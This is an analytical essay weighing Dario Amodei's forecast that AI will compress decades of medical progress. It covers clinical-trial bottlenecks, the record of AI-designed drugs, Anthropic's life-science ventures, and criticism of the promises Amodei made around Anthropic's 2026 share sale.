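The usual shortcut is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as cholesterol that stands in for the outcome patients care about. AI could help find new ones, but researchers would still have to show that changing the measurement changes the outcome. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. The main obstacles were scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process. In ageing research, no drug has yet been shown to lengthen healthy people's lives, so researchers also lack a proven treatment against which to check a surrogate.

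### The gaps in biology

Dave Ricks, Eli Lilly's chief executive, called the map of biology "still largely a blank page" in a November post and said randomised proof in humans was the slowest part. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, collected this and similar replies, including Rich Law's claim that data exists for less than 1% of biology, though it is hard to know how anyone would measure that. Ricks' two points are connected, since companies rely so heavily on human trials partly because they don't know enough biology to predict the results.

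Results in cells and animals often do not predict results in people. Mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's, so researchers give them human genes linked to rare inherited forms of the disease. Many of these mice develop the typical protein plaques but lose few neurons, and several drugs that cleared plaques in mice failed to help patients.

Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, has argued that how well laboratory models predict human outcomes matters more than how many compounds a company can test. He and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that raising the correlation between a model's results and human outcomes by 0.1 can matter as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many compounds.

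For example, suppose one in 1,000 candidate drugs would work in people, and a laboratory test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. Fewer than 1% of the drugs that pass will work. Testing ten times as many candidates produces ten times as many passes, but the proportion that work stays the same. If a better test still passes 90% of the good drugs but only 1% of the bad, about 8% of those that pass will work.

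Scannell and colleagues also coined the term "Eroom's Law" (Moore's Law backwards) for the decline in new drugs per dollar of research. OpenAI puts the fall at roughly 80-fold since 1950, despite an 800-fold improvement in one method of making compounds and a billion-fold improvement in DNA sequencing. This counts against Amodei's claim that the rest of medicine mostly follows from better tools. His best answer is that earlier tools mostly produced more drug candidates, while powerful AI could also build better tests. But Teslo points out that today's drug-development models are trained mainly on data from cells and animals. They need human data to predict human results, and that data comes from trials.

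Even a reliable animal model does not make the final trial cheap. Osteoporosis researchers have an unusually reliable rat model, and 83.7% of phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two drugs left in late-stage development. Phase III trials must record enough fractures to measure a drug's effect, so they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

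Companies prefer to invest in diseases for which trials produce results sooner. Teslo cites 2015 research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept short-term surrogate endpoints in trials for blood cancers. Faster discovery could therefore lead to many new cancer drugs over the decade but much less progress on ageing.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

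AI has so far improved drug molecules more than the choice of biological targets. By late 2023, AI-focused companies and their partners had put 75 molecules into trials, according to OpenAI. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80 to 90% of such molecules succeeded in phase I, well above the historical rate, but only about 40% of a small sample succeeded in phase II. PharmaVoice warns that the early advantage may not last. ProMarket argues that AI has largely solved the problem of choosing the wrong molecule but has done little about choosing the wrong target.

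Drugs based on wrong ideas about a disease tend to fail in phase II. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates of 47% in phase I, 28% in phase II, 55% in phase III and 92% at regulatory review. If every drug passed phase I and the other rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to only about 14%.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). GB-0895, an AI-designed asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, reached phase III in December 2025. Another of the most advanced AI-discovered drugs is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico took it from project start to phase I in under 30 months. In a small phase II trial, patients on the highest dose gained lung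 capacity over 12 weeks while those on placebo lost some. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* reports that Insilico registered a 320-patient phase III trial in July 2026, more than four years after phase I began. Human testing of rentosertib has already taken longer than its discovery did, and the largest trial is still to come.

AI drug companies have had failures and delays too. Recursion dropped its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last. Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI-drug company, had postponed its first human trials to the end of 2026, according to MedCity News. It raised $5 billion in November but had still not started the trials by early December, *Media Monitor* reported.

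The lack of an approval is weak evidence of what powerful AI could do. The rentosertib timeline is more informative, because a smarter designer would have had to wait just as long.

### The rest of the economy

Some laboratory work could go faster. Asimov Press notes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because researchers grow the DNA in *E. coli* bacteria, which divide every 20 minutes. Using *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under ten minutes, could shorten this step. Cheaper synthetic DNA would also help. Its price fell 200-fold in 25 years but has not improved since 2020. Other delays are harder to eliminate through automation. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its experiment.

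Savings like these have a limited effect on the total time. OpenAI estimates that the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years, which leaves roughly four to seven years before the 8.3 years of clinical development. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports a survey in which industry insiders said AI was cutting preclinical time by up to 70%. A cut that large for every drug would reduce the total to about 9.5 to 10.5 years. Even if the work before clinical development took no time, the remaining 8.3 years would make the whole process less than twice as fast.

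The economist Tyler Cowen argues more generally that the slowest sectors set the pace. As AI makes some tasks quick and cheap, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the time and money. Amodei can reply that this describes the wait for one drug, and that companies can develop many at once. But they would need more patients, hospitals and money for trials. In Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls a pharmaceutical company turning down a promising drug because it already had more good ones than it could afford to develop.

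The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that medical progress needs broad automation, not just automated research. History offers some support. Penicillin saved few lives until manufacturers learned to brew it in large tanks, more than a decade after its discovery, and much of the 20th century's improvement in health came from clean water, better food and greater wealth. In their view, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would still depend on the people who build instruments, make drugs and care for trial patients. The AI he describes could direct people and robots, but he does not assume that enough robots exist. He makes a fair point about the last stage, that people generally use a medicine once it exists.

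The economic argument is therefore a stronger objection to the forecast's timing than to its eventual result. If AI also automates manufacturing and hospital work, these limits will loosen, but that may take longer than 5 to 10 years.

### The replies of late 2026

Most of the experts who responded to Amodei's pitch to investors in November rejected his ten-year timeline. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in health, said it was impossible to cure all the diseases Amodei had named in that time. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said the same of cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer*. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, noted that a drug entering trials now will reach patients in the 2030s. He thinks AI could realistically help turn advanced cancer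 into a chronic condition, like HIV.

MIT Technology Review also called the date impossible, because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. At that pace, a drug would have to enter trials by late 2029 to finish them by late 2036, and one successful drug would not end a disease. This is a strong objection to the investor pitch but a weaker one to the 2024 essay, in which Amodei starts the decade later and argues that trials will get shorter. Today's average does not rule that out, although the record of personalised cancer drugs makes a fall to one year look unlikely for most diseases.

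A smaller group doubts the mechanism. Ricks expects "steady and incremental" progress because so much biology is unknown, and Law expects a few better drugs, slightly faster. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company already uses AI "for everything" but that the benefits are arriving gradually. He was talking about current tools, so his comments are only indirect evidence about powerful AI. Pfizer says its goal is to get twice as many promising drugs through late-stage trials, which would be an impressive improvement for a drug company but only a fifth of the speed-up Amodei predicts.

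## How Anthropic uses the idea

Anthropic has used the compressed 21st century as a research goal, a business plan and a promise to the public. The public promise is much bolder than the research goal, which is fairly modest, and it became bolder still in November 2026, when Anthropic was selling its shares.

### A research goal

In autumn 2025, about a year after the essay, Anthropic released Claude for Life Sciences, which helps biotech laboratories with literature reviews, lab protocols, data analysis and regulatory compliance. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) called it the company's first move into the areas of science Amodei had written about.

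In February 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with two large research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Amodei's essay and its "compressed 21st century" inspired Jonah Cool, the cell biologist who runs Anthropic's life-science partnerships, according to *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026).

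Cool's version of the idea is less ambitious than Amodei's. He wants AI agents to take over the slow analysis and coordination between discoveries, so that people reach the next experiment sooner. The Allen Institute listed four jobs for its agents: describing and sorting brain data, searching data for patterns, classifying brain cells and designing DNA. Only designing DNA goes much beyond data analysis, and Amodei meant more than data analysis when he described a virtual biologist.

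Both partners still have a reasonable link to the argument about enabling discoveries, because they make tools and datasets that many other laboratories use. Researchers at Howard Hughes's Janelia campus, for instance, developed GCaMP, a sensor that lets scientists watch neurons fire. Cool expects faster work at such places to help science as a whole. But Andy Hickl, the Allen Institute's chief technology officer, says the challenge is having the capacity to explore good ideas, rather than coming up with them. If that is true elsewhere, adding inventive minds would help less than Amodei expects, and extra capacity for routine work would help more.

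Choosing experiments well could matter more than analysing them quickly. Cool gives the example of a scientist who wants to run 100 experiments but has the resources for only 10. If 10 of the 100 would produce something useful, a scientist who chose at random would expect one success, while one with perfect foresight would get ten. Better choices could therefore in principle produce a tenfold gain without extra experiments. The real gain would be smaller, because good scientists already choose much better than at random and no model has perfect foresight.

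Anthropic's life-sciences team has adopted the tenfold figure as a target for whole research and development timelines. A new drug now takes 12 to 15 years, so the target implies 14 to 18 months, including trials. Anthropic can already point to gains of roughly this size on single tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reported a gain equivalent to a ninefold speed-up in document review, which is only one of many steps in drug development.

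### A business plan

In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for just over $400 million in shares. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*, the company was about eight months old and had no publicly known product. It had fewer than ten people, nearly all former computational biologists at the drug company Genentech, so Anthropic paid more than $40 million per person. The price was high for a start-up but small for Anthropic, at about 0.3% of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says it has raised.

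In June Anthropic introduced Claude Science, a tool meant to speed up drug development, and announced its own drug research. WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026) reported that this research would focus on overlooked diseases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also giving grants for work on rare diseases. The company has been hiring biologists and building wet laboratories, where scientists handle cells and chemicals, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*.

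By late October Anthropic also had six outside partners in drug development. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) lists them, including Bristol Myers Squibb, a large drug company, and Generate Biomedicines, which makes the asthma antibody GB-0895. Udinmwen quotes Anthropic's explanation that it has to get "deeply involved in real drug programs" to find the bottlenecks and work through them. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude will have to improve before AI can fulfil its potential in medicine.

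Some of Anthropic's own programmes target rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, a group of muscle-wasting diseases, and could become a useful test of the forecast. On the usual schedule, a programme started in mid-2026 would lead to an approved drug between 2038 and 2041. Approval by 2036 would save two to five years. The tenfold target would require approval around the end of 2027, which looks out of reach.

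But the business does not depend on the forecast coming true. Drug companies will pay for software that writes their trial reports faster, even if it never helps to cure anything. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) described curing diseases as the company's plan for sustaining growth after the share sale. Mowshowitz, reading the same prospectus, thinks the core plan is to use AI to build better AI. The spending fits his reading better. He puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 2,000 times the price of Coefficient Bio, though the same computers could also run Amodei's virtual biologists.

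### A public promise

Amodei used the phrase in a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*. He kept the main condition, that AI must first be able to work alongside the best human scientists, and posed the tenfold speed-up as a question.

In August 2026 Amodei said the claim that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it was deceptive. He conceded in the same statement that AI companies had not delivered, and said that actually curing cancer would win back trust. Constantin noted that the statement came weeks before Anthropic's expected listing. By September Amodei was again claiming that AI will cure cancer.

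Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. In a letter to investors, the seven co-founders wrote, without giving a deadline, that AI would "profoundly accelerate" progress in medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes an even more cautious statement, apparently about the ART enzyme system, which "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing".

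Amodei was less careful in the video of about 42 minutes with which Anthropic began marketing the shares on 10 November. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles".

### The video and the essay

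EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the essay made its timeline conditional on powerful AI and set a different aim for each disease. The table shows how much stronger the video's claim is than the essay's if "relics of the past" means roughly "eradicated", as smallpox has been.

| Disease | The essay's forecast | What the video adds |
|---|---|---|
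| Cancer | Cuts of 95% or more in cases and deaths "seem possible"; some rare cancers may persist | The remaining 5% |
| Alzheimer's | A "good chance" of eventual prevention; existing damage may be very hard to reverse | Help for people who already have it |
| Heart disease | Improved treatment, with no target | Near-elimination |
| Mental illness | Most of it "can probably be cured"; structural conditions may be harder | The harder conditions |

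A 95% cut in cancer deaths would be a wonderful result, but it would not make the disease a relic. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so at today's numbers around half a million would still die of it annually.

Amodei had already used this image in a 2024 essay. After several pages of qualifications, he wrote that he hoped his friends' children would grow up to hear of disease the way people now hear of scurvy or bubonic plague. In the video he predicts it, and the only qualification in the sentence is "I think." He attached "if we do this right" to the age of miracles, though a generous listener could take it to cover the diseases too.

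The forecast's end date has barely moved. Amodei wrote in the essay that achieving the whole list "7-12 years from now" would fit an aggressive AI timeline. He allowed about two years for powerful AI to arrive and 5 to 10 for the medicine, which gives a range of 2031 to 2036. A decade from the video ends in 2036, the last year of that range.

The video therefore turns the slow end of an aggressive scenario into the deadline for an unconditional prediction. If powerful AI arrives in late 2028, which is within Amodei's recent estimates, the essay's forecast runs to 2038, but the video leaves only eight years for the medical progress. That is still within the essay's range of 5 to 10 years, so the video does not contradict the essay, but it rules out the slower outcomes that the essay allowed.

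### The charge of salesmanship

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, wrote that Amodei's promises would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush. Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos, and a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding its investors. Marcus collected several posts making the same comparison. In one, the journalist Charlotte Alter asked how saying that AI "can" cure cancer differs from Holmes saying that Theranos "can" test blood, if both mean only that it may be possible one day.

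Alter's comparison of Amodei to Holmes is only partly fair. Holmes told investors that a machine already worked when it did not, whereas Amodei is predicting what future systems will do, and anyone can see that they have not done it yet. Anthropic also has a working product, and Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. The comparison is fairer as a complaint about confidence, since both executives asked investors to be excited about medical benefits that nobody could check.

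The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that making such claims in a share offering reeks "of desperation", TechSpot reported. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so it seems unlikely to have been desperate for money. The timing is harder to defend, because in 2024 Amodei said that one reason to say little about AI's benefits was to avoid "talking your book", traders' slang for praising whatever you have invested in. He thought doing too much of it was "bad for your soul". He also disliked AI executives who talked like prophets leading their people to salvation, which is difficult to reconcile with talk of an age of miracles.

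Amodei's best defence is that he published the forecast two years before the share sale, at greater length and with his reasoning open to criticism. This is good but not conclusive evidence that he believes it, because Anthropic was raising money from private investors in 2024 too. The founders' letter also helps him, since investors who read it would have seen the word "potentially". But the letter is a formal document, and lawyers had a strong reason to want that word in it, because US law protects many corporate forecasts but not those made in initial public offerings. Far more people saw the video clip, one copy of which had 2.45 million views on X within two days.

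Amodei's critics are largely right that he dropped the qualifications to his forecast when he had shares to sell, but the charge that he made up a medical story to sell them is weak. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the critics directly. Constantin compared their objections with the founders' letter, which was already two weeks old.

### The benefits as a reason to get the risks right

Amodei's case for building AI depends on the forecast. He thinks powerful AI could be extremely dangerous, so he needs a very large benefit to justify developing it. In the essay he called the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. On this view, the more diseases AI could cure, the more people stand to lose if companies handle the risks badly.

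In 2024 Amodei said Anthropic would go on talking mostly about risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas a company's actions could greatly change the risks. That argument gave Anthropic little reason to develop drugs itself. By August 2026 he was saying that Anthropic was expanding its work in biology very quickly to make good on promises it had not yet kept. The two positions are compatible if the public will only tolerate AI companies that produce visible benefits, but the essay did not make this argument about trust.

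In the video, he said explicitly that the company that "gets the risks right" will also have society's "license to operate". Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, called this the most compelling justification he had seen for Anthropic's approach, but doubted that it would work, because too much doom and gloom could leave people trusting no AI company. Alheli Picazo, one of the critics Marcus quoted, had the opposite worry, that each fantastical promise strengthens the case against trusting the people who make it. Amodei's remarks in August suggest that he would have agreed with Picazo.

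The forecast also strengthens the case against delaying AI. If powerful AI would prevent most cancer deaths, the extra year or two that Amodei wants before models reach critical capabilities could result in more than ten million deaths. He can accept those deaths only if he thinks the delay makes a much larger disaster less likely. Investors would have learned little about this tradeoff from the prospectus. Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk in it and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety.
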